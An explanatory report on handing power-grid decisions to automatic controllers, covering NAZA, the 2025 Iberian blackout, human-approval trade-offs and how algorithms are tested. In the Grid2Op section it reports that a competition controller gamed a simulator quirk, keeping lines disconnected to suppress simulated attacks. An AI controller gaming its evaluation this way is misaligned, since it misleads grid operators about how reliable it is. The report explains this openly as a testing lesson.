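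Repeated measurement can't correct a value with the wrong sign. If the controller uses +0.36 and the true value is −0.27, each order adds to the overload, and the controller responds with more of the same orders until the farms and batteries reach their limits or the line's protection acts. A system operator checking such a controller should find out which switching actions can reverse a sign, and make sure the controller gets new values or stops when one of them happens.

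A controller can also run out of generation to cut. According to CRE, solar capacity on low-voltage lines run by Enedis, France's main distribution company, grew from 5.5 to 11.5 gigawatts between 2021 and 2024. The network companies can't control most of it remotely. In some places, the farms they can control are no longer enough to relieve the congestion, even if the algorithm works as well as it did when it went into service.

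### What NAZA's record does and doesn't include

CRE reports that RTE had three NAZA controllers in service at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. RTE (2026) reports 18 at the end of 2024, up from eight a year earlier. CRE has set targets of ten new controllers in each of 2025 and 2026, and 15 in each of 2027 and 2028. If RTE meets them, it will have 65 or 68 by the end of 2028, depending on which 2024 count is used.

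These figures show that RTE trusts the controllers enough to keep installing them, but not how often a controller cut too much, cut too little or stopped working, which another system operator would most want to know. In November 2024, CRE described the roll-out as moderate so far. It also found that most French network operators weren't following up the results of their trials well enough, and asked for proper cost-benefit analyses, including while trials are still running.

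Total curtailment isn't a good measure of NAZA's performance either. RTE aims to lose no more than 0.3% of renewable output a year to limited grid capacity. The provisional loss was 0.08–0.16% in 2022, about 0.31% in 2023 and 0.52–0.66% in 2024. More controllers came into service over these years, but they didn't necessarily cause the rise. RTE also connected more wind and solar farms, and its policy is to accept some curtailment rather than build enough grid for every peak.

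A fairer test would compare each action with what the older method would have done at the same moment. In 2018, Straub and colleagues described simple rules then in use, such as cutting all or half of the generation in an area. Suppose an area is producing 200 MW and must cut 30 MW to relieve a line. The "half" rule would cut 100 MW, so a controller that cut only 30 MW would save 140 MWh over two hours. RTE could make this calculation for every NAZA action if it records the flows and available output at the time. The saving also depends on the farms' equipment. In 2018, the controls at each farm could only shut it off completely or leave it alone, so a controller that needed to cut 3 MW might have had to shut off a 12 MW farm.

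Batteries reduce the need to waste power, and RTE has also tested controlling them automatically. In July 2021, it opened the first of three sites in a trial called RINGO, which were to have about 100 MWh of storage in total (RTE, 2021). Algorithms use live measurements to charge the batteries when there is too much wind or solar power for the lines, and discharge them afterwards. RTE planned to run the trial for three years. A battery can absorb surplus power only until it is full. The 30 MW battery in the simulations held 30 MWh, so it could charge at full power for only an hour, while a windy spell can last all day. An automatic controller therefore still needs permission to curtail wind and solar output.

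### Rerouting power around a fault

Distribution grids have used automatic switching for years. The usual name is fault location, isolation and service restoration. Take a line that serves 1,200 customers in three sections of 400, with a switch between each section and the next. A tree falls on the middle section:

1. A relay detects the fault and opens the circuit breaker at the substation. All 1,200 customers lose power.
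2. Sensors along the line show that the fault current passed the first switch but not the second, so the fault must be between them.
3. The system opens both switches to isolate the middle section.
4. It closes the breaker at the substation, which restores the first section.
5. It checks whether a neighbouring line has enough spare capacity. If so, it closes a switch that connects the third section to that line.

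The 400 customers in the middle wait for a repair crew. Some utilities let the system carry out steps 3 to 5 by itself. Others use approval mode, in which an operator checks the plan first.

How much does the operator's check cost? Suppose the repair takes 90 minutes, automatic switching takes one minute and switching with a check takes six. The comparison looks like this:

| | No switching before the repair | Operator checks first | Fully automatic |
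|---|---|---|---|
| Total customer-minutes without power | 108,000 | 40,800 | 36,800 |
| Customers without power for more than five minutes | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |

Most of the benefit comes from having remote switches and a plan. Removing the operator's check restores power five minutes sooner for 800 customers, which saves another 4,000 customer-minutes, or about 4% of the original total. The usual US reliability statistics exaggerate this difference because they leave out interruptions of five minutes or less. By that measure, automatic switching cuts the number of interrupted customers by two-thirds, while switching with an operator's check doesn't reduce it at all.

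It is also hard to compare utilities that switch automatically with those where an operator checks first. A utility may automate its simplest lines and keep the operator's check where a mistake would be more dangerous. One utility's lines may also have more switches than another's, or neighbouring lines with more spare capacity. The number of customers who would have lost power without the system is always an estimate. A better test would use both methods on similar lines of the same utility and count every minute without power.

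Automatic restoration can go wrong at several steps. If a sensor fails, the system may locate the fault in the wrong section and reconnect the damaged one. Protective equipment will then disconnect it again, but until then anyone near a fallen wire is in danger. Utilities therefore block automatic reconnection on lines where crews are working, but someone has to remember to set the block.

A less obvious weakness of step 5 is that rooftop solar panels can hide part of the load. Suppose customers in the third section were using 5 MW just before the fault, but 2 MW came from their own panels, so the section drew only 3 MW from the grid. The neighbouring line has 4 MW to spare, so the software transfers the section to it. The panels switch off in a power cut and stay off for several minutes after the supply returns, so the neighbouring line has to supply all 5 MW and overloads. Software that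 could make this transfer safely ten years ago can overload the line today because customers have since installed solar panels.

### Schemes that act when a line fails

A remedial action scheme carries out a prepared response to a particular event on the transmission grid. For example, lines A and B each carry 560 MW towards the city. Without a scheme, the operators have to reduce the flow on these lines before anything fails. A scheme could instead disconnect 150 MW of wind immediately after A fails, leaving B carrying 970 MW, or 97% of its limit. The scheme would disconnect no wind on days when A stays in service, which is nearly all of them.

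Engineers usually choose the trigger and the size of the response in advance, using simulations. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) points out that this work is slow and tends to produce overly cautious settings, so schemes cut more generation than they need to. If A and B carried only 505 MW each, losing A would overload B by 10 MW, but a scheme with a fixed response would still disconnect 150 MW. NAZA avoids this kind of waste by repeating its calculation, but it depends on many more measurements and its behaviour is harder to check in advance.

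A scheme like this also makes its own failure more serious. Before the scheme, operators kept the flows low enough that losing A would not overload B. With it, they can leave both lines at 560 MW. If A fails and the scheme doesn't act, B is overloaded and may also disconnect, in which case the city loses all 1,120 MW. This is one reason such schemes go through a formal review in North America before they enter service.

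Protection systems can fail by not acting when they should or by acting when they shouldn't. NERC counts both as misoperations and divides them by the total number of times protection systems operated. If protection operated 1,000 times in a region and 60 of those were misoperations, the rate would be 6%. The rate doesn't measure how much of the time protection is out of order.

An average over thousands of relays is little help in judging a remedial action scheme that may act once every few years. Neither of France's two automatic schemes for protecting against low voltage was triggered in 2024, according to RTE's annual safety report, *Bilan sûreté 2024* (2025). That year therefore provided no evidence of whether they would work in an emergency. Even five correct operations in a row wouldn't prove much, because a scheme that fails one time in five has about a one in three chance of doing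 that.

### Britain's bulk battery instructions

Britain's Open Balancing Platform sends many dispatch instructions at once, which solves a problem with manual dispatch. An operator who needs 200 MW quickly can call on one gas plant or ten 20 MW batteries. Sending ten instructions by hand takes longer, so the operator may choose the gas plant even if it costs more. In industry terms, the batteries have been "skipped".

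Suppose the operator needs the power for half an hour, and the batteries offer it at £70 per MWh while the gas plant charges £90. Skipping the batteries adds £2,000 to the cost. The grid stays secure either way, so this decision is fairly safe to automate. A poor choice wastes money, but the operator can correct it with the next batch of instructions.

A skip rate measures how much of the cheaper power operators passed over, and it depends heavily on which units count as available. Suppose five of the ten batteries are behind a congested line, so their power can't reach the place that needs it. The operator uses the other five and takes the remaining 100 MW from the gas plant. The skip rate is 50% if it includes all ten batteries, and zero if it includes only those the operator could have used. The rate also depends on whether nearly empty batteries are counted. So a fall in the skip rate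 is good evidence for the platform only if the rules for excluding units stay the same.

Excluding too many units is also a risk. If the software marks a unit as unavailable by mistake, the unit disappears from both the operator's list and the skip rate, and its owner may be the only person who notices. NESO's technology plan for the 2027 and 2028 financial years has separate investments for the Open Balancing Programme and "Dispatch Transparency". Keeping them separate is sensible, because an operator who approves 200 instructions at once can't explain afterwards why each unit was or wasn't included.

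### What these systems have in common

| System | What it can do | What limits the harm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAZA | Cut generation in one area | Limits on each farm, and separate line protection | Outdated picture of the grid, or too little generation it can control |
| Automatic restoration | Operate certain switches on a few lines | Breakers that open again on a fault | Wrong fault location, or hidden demand |
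| Remedial action scheme | Carry out one prepared response | Fixed trigger and size | Doesn't act, or acts when it shouldn't |
| Open Balancing Platform | Send instructions to units that offered power | An operator approves each batch | Leaves out cheaper units |

All four systems do a narrow job, and engineers can state in advance what a correct result is. The three that act by themselves rely on well-understood physics. Generation, demand and the grid's connections determine the flow on a line, so engineers can check a predicted flow against a simulator or the next measurement. A controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error would need other evidence, because nobody could read its rules and check them this way.

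The damage each system can do by itself is also limited. A NAZA controller that goes badly wrong can cut all the generation it controls in its area, which would be expensive, but the rest of the grid could normally replace the lost power. This limit is weaker if many controllers use the same software or data, because one faulty update could then affect 60 areas at once. RTE's safety report gives some reason for concern about updates in general. It recorded 23 significant events involving control-room tools and communications in 2024, up from around ten a year since 2021, and the main cause was changes to the tools used for grid studies.

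Independent protection is probably the strongest reason to accept automatic control, but it protects equipment better than it protects customers. If NAZA fails to clear an overload, a relay will disconnect the line before it is damaged. The power then moves to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Straub and colleagues call this kind of cascade one of the main dangers in running a grid. A system operator shouldn't assume the relays make a controller's failure safe unless it has also checked that the grid can lose the lines they would disconnect.

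The record of each system also gives little evidence of what happens when several of them act at once. Suppose a line needs 10 MW of relief, and two controllers that can't see each other's orders each cut 10 MW. Both then see spare capacity and restore what they cut, and the overload comes back. CRE asked RTE and Enedis to make NAZA compatible with Reflex by January 2026. Reflex is a project in which Enedis uses curtailment to connect more wind and solar farms to its own grid.

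RTE's *R&D Strategic Roadmap* (2025) warns that local controllers could raise costs by responding in conflicting ways. RTE plans to develop a system to coordinate them and tools to help operators account for their effects. Better real-time congestion management could avoid another €2–3 billion of investment by 2040, a large incentive to go further. But RTE aims to have the coordination system ready for industrial development only by 2030. If RTE meets its targets, more than 60 NAZA controllers will have been in service for over a year by then.

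## Choosing which decisions to hand over

The first practical step in a handover is to list the decisions operators make and describe each one narrowly enough to judge. "Voltage control" is too broad, because it covers everything from one switch at a substation to the choice of power stations that run tomorrow. "Connect this reactor when the voltage stays above 415 kilovolts" is narrow enough. The system operator can then ask six questions about each decision:

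- How much time is there to act, and how long do people need to notice the problem, decide and carry out the action?
- Can somebody undo the action, and how soon?
- What is the worst result of acting wrongly, and of not acting?
- Do the measurements cover everything the decision depends on?
- How often does the decision come up? Frequent decisions take up more of operators' time, and they leave more records for judging an algorithm.
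- How much of the right answer can engineers write down beforehand?

Adding the answers into a single score would be a mistake, because a decision that is frequent, well measured and easy to write down is still a poor candidate for handing over if one wrong action can black out a city.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the strongest recent evidence that waiting for an operator can be dangerous, but some automatic actions that day also did harm.

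### Overvoltage and shunt reactors

A transmission line supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies depends on its voltage, and the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current, so a heavily loaded line absorbs more than it supplies. A lightly loaded line supplies more than it absorbs, which raises the voltage around it. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, explains that this is common on sunny days, when solar panels supply nearby customers and less power crosses the transmission grid. Too much voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect it.

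A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power and so lowers the voltage. Its absorption grows with the square of the voltage, so a reactor that absorbs 150 megavars at 400 kilovolts (kV) absorbs about 165 at 420 kV. The reactor is either on or off, whereas a generator with automatic voltage control can adjust its absorption continuously.

In Spain, operators switched the reactors by hand. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, convened an expert panel to investigate the blackout. According to its briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Spain had about 58% of its reactor capacity connected at 12:32. Operators couldn't connect the rest in time.

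Some of those reactors had been on earlier, but operators disconnected them because voltage fell during two episodes in the half hour before the blackout, when power flows and voltages oscillated. A power plant in Badajoz, in south-west Spain, set off the first episode, which mainly affected Spain and Portugal. In the second, generators in distant parts of the European grid swung against each other. Operators also cut exports to France and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage.

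### The last 24 seconds

Voltage began to climb quickly at 12:32:00. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that at a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 megavars for every 100 MW it produces. Cutting 500 MW therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption.

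Then generators began to disconnect:

| Time | Event | Seconds since the first disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect in five provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid | 22 |
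| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all out of service | 24 |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars, so losing them raised the voltage, just as switching off a large reactor would. The higher voltage caused other relays to disconnect more plants, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage again.

An operator had very little chance of stopping this. Suppose an operator needed 20 seconds to notice the rise, 40 to choose a reactor and 10 to send the command. Starting at 12:32:00, the operator would connect the first reactor at 12:33:10, 13 seconds after the first disconnection and six seconds before the second.

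The official scale for classifying grid incidents is also too slow for an event like this, because it counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to the panel's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

### Would automatic reactors have prevented the blackout?

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's recommendation on reactors as a call for system operators to replace manual switching with automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker recommendation to analyse approaches to automatic activation in detail and consider a common European one where appropriate. Regulators shouldn't treat the stronger version as a requirement, especially as all the panel's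 recommendations are voluntary.

There is good evidence that absorbing more reactive power would have helped. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's transmission system operator, cites simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout doesn't happen if conventional power stations absorb more of it. Automatic switching is also proven. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US research institute, reports that RTE uses it for about half of its reactors and similar equipment in France. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasting seven seconds led 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

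But an automatic scheme might have acted too late as well. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within the normal European limit of 420 kV. A controller set to connect a reactor there at 420 kV would not yet have acted. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) makes the related point that voltage can stay within its limits while changing too fast to be secure. To act in time, the controller would have needed a lower threshold or a second trigger based on how fast the voltage was rising.

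The controller would also have needed a delay, because one of the two oscillations repeated about every five seconds, and responding to every swing would have kept switching reactors on and off. Waiting 15 seconds avoids this, but only three seconds passed between the disconnections near Badajoz and the loss of step with Europe.

As Albustami and Taha note, the panel concluded that only equipment that adjusts continuously, such as generators with automatic voltage control and some power electronics, could have limited the voltage in the final 38 seconds. Red Eléctrica (2025) had already argued that reactors can't make up for power stations that fail to control voltage. The company has an interest in shifting attention from its own switching to the generators, but the panel's finding supports its argument. Automatic reactors would probably have helped most before the first disconnection, by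 keeping the voltage further from the point where relays act.

Manual switching was also only one of many causes. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage, which left no margin. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation, far more than the single loss that N-1 security covers.

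These disconnections were automatic. Some relays had thresholds below the required level, and some acted instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Each relay protected its own plant, but together they spread the failure across Spain.

Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls, also worked as designed but failed to stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on power lines, and Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, concludes that this raised the voltage further.

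The blackout is therefore good evidence for automating reactor switching, but not for automating every urgent decision. In some cases it is better to make the decision unnecessary. By late October 2026, Spain had enabled 15 gigawatts of renewable plants to help control voltage, or 46% of the capacity that could do so (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). If these plants respond to voltage themselves, operators have fewer urgent reactor decisions to make.

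### When human approval is a hazard

Requiring human approval can be a hazard in an emergency because a late response has the same effect as a refusal. Whether approval makes the grid safer depends on how often operators stop bad actions and how often they delay good ones.

Suppose an algorithm proposes 1,000 reactor actions a year, of which 2% are wrong. Operators reviewing the actions for approval catch 80% of the wrong ones, and each catch saves €5,000. Approval therefore saves 16 × €5,000, or €80,000 a year. Suppose also that once every ten years the grid needs a reactor within seconds, that approval comes too late half the time, and that the resulting blackout costs €100 million. The expected cost of waiting for approval is 0.1 × 0.5 × €100 million, or €5 million a year.

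With these invented figures, approval costs far more than it saves. That would change if the algorithm could also cause a blackout by switching wrongly at a bad moment. Approval would then pay for itself if it prevented one such blackout about every 20 years, so the choice depends mostly on rare failures.

Faster switching also means more changes to the grid between security checks. EPRI found that Spanish operators made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. If contingency analysis ran every five minutes, operators would have taken about 12 actions between one result and the next. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review and had an interest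 in criticism of the system operator. The problem is still real, and an algorithm that switches faster would make it worse unless it checks the effect of each action.

Albustami and Taha's method predicts whether a switching action or the loss of a plant would cause relays to disconnect other plants. In simulations on five grids, one of them with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that caused such disconnections within the few moments that relays take to act, but it has not yet been proven in a control room.

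A system operator can use different modes for different conditions. Its staff could plan reactor switching as they do today, while a controller connects a reactor by itself if voltage passes an emergency threshold. Staff would still decide in the hundreds of cases where they have time, and the few urgent cases would no longer have to wait for them.

### Four decisions compared

The table applies the six questions to four decisions on a typical transmission grid. The answers are initial judgments that a system operator would replace with its own figures.

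| | Reactor switching | Battery dispatch | Line switching for congestion | Load shedding and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Seconds to shed, hours to restore |
| Reversible? | Yes, with some wear | Yes, apart from the energy used | Usually, if the breakers work and the grid hasn't changed | Power can return, but the harm to customers remains |
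| Worst result of a wrong action | Voltage leaves its limits and plants disconnect | Many batteries make the same mistake at once | Other lines overload in a cascade | Needless power cuts, or a second collapse |
| Measurements | Good at substations, poor inside power plants | Good if charge levels are up to date | Good for flows, poor for neighbours' plans | Good for frequency, poor for rooftop solar |
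| How often | Many times a day | Up to hundreds of instructions a day | From daily to a few times a month | Once in several years |
| Can engineers write the rule? | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes for low frequency, hardly for restoration |
| Suggested mode | Supervised automatic | Supervised automatic, with a cap on total power | Approval | Unattended automatic for shedding, advice for restoration |

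Reactor switching is the best candidate for a new handover. An operator can have too little time to act, the action is easy to undo, and a fairly simple rule covers most cases. It may not need AI. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said nothing in the panel's recommendations was high technology, according to Swissinfo's *Expertos europeos recomiendan medidas de control de voltaje*.

The last column combines two decisions that belong in different modes. If "load shedding and restoration" were a single entry on the list, a system operator might automate both because shedding must be fast, or neither because restoration is hard to specify.

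### When the answers conflict

Load shedding has to happen within seconds, which leaves no time for human approval, even though the harm to a customer whose medical equipment loses power can't be undone. People therefore have to decide beforehand what triggers it, how large each step is and which customers are exempt. Small steps limit the damage from a false trigger. On a 20,000 MW grid, a faulty reading that sets off a 5% step cuts off 1,000 MW of demand, while a 20% step would cut off 4,000 MW.

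The trigger also has to fit the problem. In Spain the scheme responded correctly to low frequency, but the underlying problem was high voltage. Even when automatic action is the only option fast enough, it may not be sufficient. In July 2025, part of the Czech grid separated from the rest. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), the gap between generation and demand there was so large that load shedding couldn't prevent an immediate collapse.

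Switching a reactor is easy to undo, but each operation wears its breaker. EPRI found that Spanish operators had switched one reactor six times in three hours. An algorithm should have a daily limit of, say, four operations per reactor in normal conditions, but the limit should lift when voltage becomes dangerous. Otherwise, a reactor that used up its four by noon would be unavailable at 12:32, when the grid needed it most.

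A wrong instruction to one 20 MW battery does little damage, but wrong instructions to many at once can be dangerous. If a software error switches 50 of them from discharging to charging at full power, the grid loses 1,000 MW of supply and gains 1,000 MW of demand. That 2,000 MW swing isn't far short of the 2,500 MW of generation that Spain lost in the cascade. Operators can't judge hundreds of instructions one by one, so capping the total change in power per minute is a better safeguard than asking them to approve each instruction.

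**A switching action can be reversible in principle but not in practice.** An operator can close a line's breakers and open them again, but the grid may have changed in between. Spanish operators connected 11 lines during the oscillations in April 2025. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that damping, which measures how quickly oscillations die away, rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and 4% in the second. The extra lines also made the overvoltage worse. Disconnecting them would have lowered the voltage but might have brought the oscillations back.

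EPRI is more sceptical about how much the lines helped. It estimated damping close to zero during the oscillations and argues that starting generators with suitable stabilising equipment generally works better. The effect also depends on which line operators choose. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues simulated the western North American grid as it was in 1996 and disconnected each of three lines between Oregon and California in turn. Disconnecting either of two lines reduced damping from 4.8% to about 2%, but disconnecting the third reduced it to −4.1%, so the swings would grow.

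The Spanish operators were following an agreed procedure. An algorithm following the same procedure would have connected the same lines, only faster, and also raised the voltage. A written rule is therefore not enough to make line switching safe to automate, whether the aim is to damp oscillations or relieve congestion. In approval mode, operators at least have time to check how a switching action would affect voltage and to ask the neighbouring control room about its plans.

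**Some urgent decisions rely on poor measurements.** Spanish operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they required from generators and what they received, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). Distribution companies had no production data from plants smaller than 1 MW, mainly rooftop solar. Many relays measured voltage inside a plant or behind a transformer, where it can differ from the voltage shown in the control room.

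Human approval helps little here, because the operator sees the same incomplete data as the algorithm and has no time to phone the plant. The system operator should fix the measurements first, and run the grid with a larger margin until they are fixed. This is less of a problem for NAZA, because repeated measurements show whether its last order worked.

Restoring a grid after a blackout takes hours, so operators have time to consider each step. But they rarely have to do it, and the conditions differ each time. In 2025, attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Voice communications failed at some distribution companies and power stations, and rooftop solar made the newly restarted areas hard to keep stable. In October 2026, Spain's regulator, CNMC, warned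 that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

An algorithm could still save operators time by working out which lines to energise first and how much demand each restarted area can carry. Advice mode suits that role because a wrong step can black out an area again, and the algorithm may have lost the data links it depends on. The expert panel recommended realistic tests of restarting power stations at least every three years. System operators could also use those tests to try out the algorithm's advice.

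## Testing an algorithm beside the operators

Before an algorithm can switch reactors or lines, the system operator has to know whether its decisions are good enough. The system operator can test the algorithm on replayed past days and on a simulated grid, and then on live data in shadow mode, where software records the algorithm's decisions but nobody carries them out. Having operators approve its actions one at a time should be the last test, because it is the only one in which a bad decision can reach the real grid.

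### Replaying past days

In a replay, engineers give the algorithm the measurements and forecasts from a past moment and calculate what its decision would have done to the grid. A computer can replay years of records in days. The results show how often the algorithm keeps the grid within limits, how much its choices cost and how long they take to compute.

*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 120,000 snapshots of real operating data from the East China Grid and tested five agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Three of the five succeeded in 99.57 to 99.66% of cases, and each decision took less than 20 milliseconds. An algorithm with that success rate that made a decision every five minutes would still fail about once a day.

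Separate snapshots also hide the consequences of a mistake. If the algorithm chooses an action at 14:00 that would overload a line, the 14:05 snapshot still reflects what the operators did, so the overload doesn't appear in it. Tracing the consequences requires a simulator that recalculates the grid after every action.

The algorithm must also get only the information that operators had at the time. Suppose the forecast was for 560 MW on each of lines A and B, but only 480 MW arrived. The operators were right to act on the forecast, but a replay that used the later measurement would make their action look like a waste of money.

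Past days can also look easier than they were, because operators had already dealt with the worst problems. If they cut a wind farm's output at 10:00, the record for 14:00 doesn't show the problem they prevented. Engineers can reverse such actions in the simulator so that the algorithm is tested on the original problem.

A replay score means little without something to compare it with. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) builds such a reference from real TenneT data. Its exact method finds every plan for the day that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The measures are line loading, open couplers, the number of switching actions and the time spent away from the normal arrangement. On a very congested day, this took under three minutes once the computer had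 calculated the flows for each arrangement. The exact method found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads that the team's own faster search had missed. Comparing the algorithm only with operators might not have revealed these plans.

### Simulated grids and the Grid2Op competitions

On a simulated grid, the algorithm's decisions affect the conditions it has to handle next. The best-known simulator is Grid2Op, which RTE built and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions use. Every five simulated minutes, an agent receives the state of the grid and can switch lines, rearrange a substation, change generation or do nothing. In the 2026 competition, a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if its loading passes 200%. An agent completes a scenario if it keeps the grid running to the end.

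The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the leading agent in that competition combined reinforcement learning with imitation of example decisions. By 2022 the leading method searched through possible sequences of actions and was modelled on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. A leading agent in 2023 combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules.

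High scores from those years can overstate how reliable an agent would be in a control room, where it gets only one attempt. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) reports an agent that operated the grid successfully in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. But the agent's choices were partly random, and it had at least 14 attempts at each scenario, only one of which had to succeed. An agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14.

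Agents were also hard to compare because competitors chose their own inputs and short lists of permitted actions. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, set out a standard test with RTE, National Grid ESO and the German system operator 50Hertz. It has 39 tasks on seven versions of grids with 14 to 118 substations, and each scenario lasts a month. The researchers found that two simple habits of human operators greatly improved every learning method they tried: reconnecting lines when possible, and leaving the grid alone when nothing is wrong.

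*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the top five entries in the 2026 competition, which used a grid with 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. The controller lists promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, and in both phases of the competition 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

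The team also ran simpler controllers on 764 other simulated weeks:

| Controller | Weeks completed out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Full controller, without deliberately opening certain lines | 679 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| An existing optimiser for generation and batteries, by itself | 70 |

The comparison with doing nothing shows that the controller is useful on this grid. The second row shows how an algorithm can gain from a quirk of the test. The simulation includes an opponent that disconnects lines without warning, but it can't start a new attack in a region where one of its possible targets is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region, and attacks over the 764 weeks fell from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not prevent storm damage nearby, and it would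 leave less spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain this openly, but a system operator that saw only the final score would not know how the controller had achieved it.

Developers can also fit an algorithm to the test scenarios without meaning to. The team ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on one set of 208 weeks before the final test on a different set. The final version completed slightly more weeks on the new set, 189 instead of 184, but its score, which also counts cost and renewable energy use, fell from 72.93 to 64.39. The team hasn't found the cause. A system operator should likewise keep some of its past days hidden from the developers until the final test.

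The 19 failed weeks can't be turned into a failure rate for a real grid. Attacks in each region were due about every 32 hours, far more often than most real grids unexpectedly lose important lines. But the agent had a list of those lines and a simulator that matched the grid it was controlling, apart from the attacks, which made its task easier.

Little of the 2026 result came from machine learning. The team tried learned components in three places and detected no benefit, although other models might do better. This is partly good news for a handover, because controllers that learn their behaviour are harder to check.

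A simulator can't test an algorithm against conditions its builders left out. In Spain, some relays disconnected power plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A simulator using the official settings would have shown those plants still running, and a reactor controller could have passed every test in it.

### Language-model agents

Some newer tools use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the US. An engineer types a request in ordinary English, and the language model chooses which standard engineering programs to run, then explains the results. The numbers are supposed to come only from those programs, which reduces the risk that the model will invent figures.

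Jin and colleagues used standard test grids with 14 to 300 connection points, and no data from a control room. On the 118-point grid, all six language models found the cheapest way to run the generators every time. When the researchers asked for the five lines whose loss would matter most, five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list and 165%. The researchers attribute this to differences between the models but don't establish which answer is right. The grid has fewer than 200 lines and transformers, so an ordinary program could simulate the loss of each one and show which overload figure is correct.

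In one of the paper's sample runs, the agent reported a solution in which customers used 4,242 MW but generators produced only 3,868 MW. The agent noted the gap and suggested a reporting error, yet the automatic quality check gave the solution 7.2 out of 10. Generation has to cover consumption and losses, so a check for a real control room should reject that result.

These models date from 2025, as do the leading models that did badly in an EPRI quiz on grid engineering (Behr, 2025, *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*). Current models are much stronger. How to test such agents is the more lasting question. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) argues against comparing answers with a single reference solution, because an engineering problem can have many acceptable ones. It also argues against using a second language model to mark the explanation, because fluent reasoning can earn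 an unsound decision a good mark. It is better to run the proposed action through a grid calculation and check whether it breaks any limit.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) adds a useful check on how an agent reaches its answer. It has agents search a 39-point test grid for the most damaging pairs of failures, and records whether each agent checked its findings in a simulator, repeated earlier checks, and backed its report with evidence. If only answers were scored, an agent that guessed correctly without checking could do well.

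eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), is meant for control rooms. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe a language model that suggests actions and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, that tests them. The operator sees only the suggestions that pass, and decides. The one result in their report concerns a different job, which is matching the names of equipment in two models of the same grid. The tool did it in minutes, while staff normally take weeks. That saves a lot of work, but it isn't evidence about decisions. By June 2026, the laboratory had an alarm tool that runs on a utility's own computers. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents it without accuracy figures and lists extreme events and the lack of training data among the remaining obstacles.

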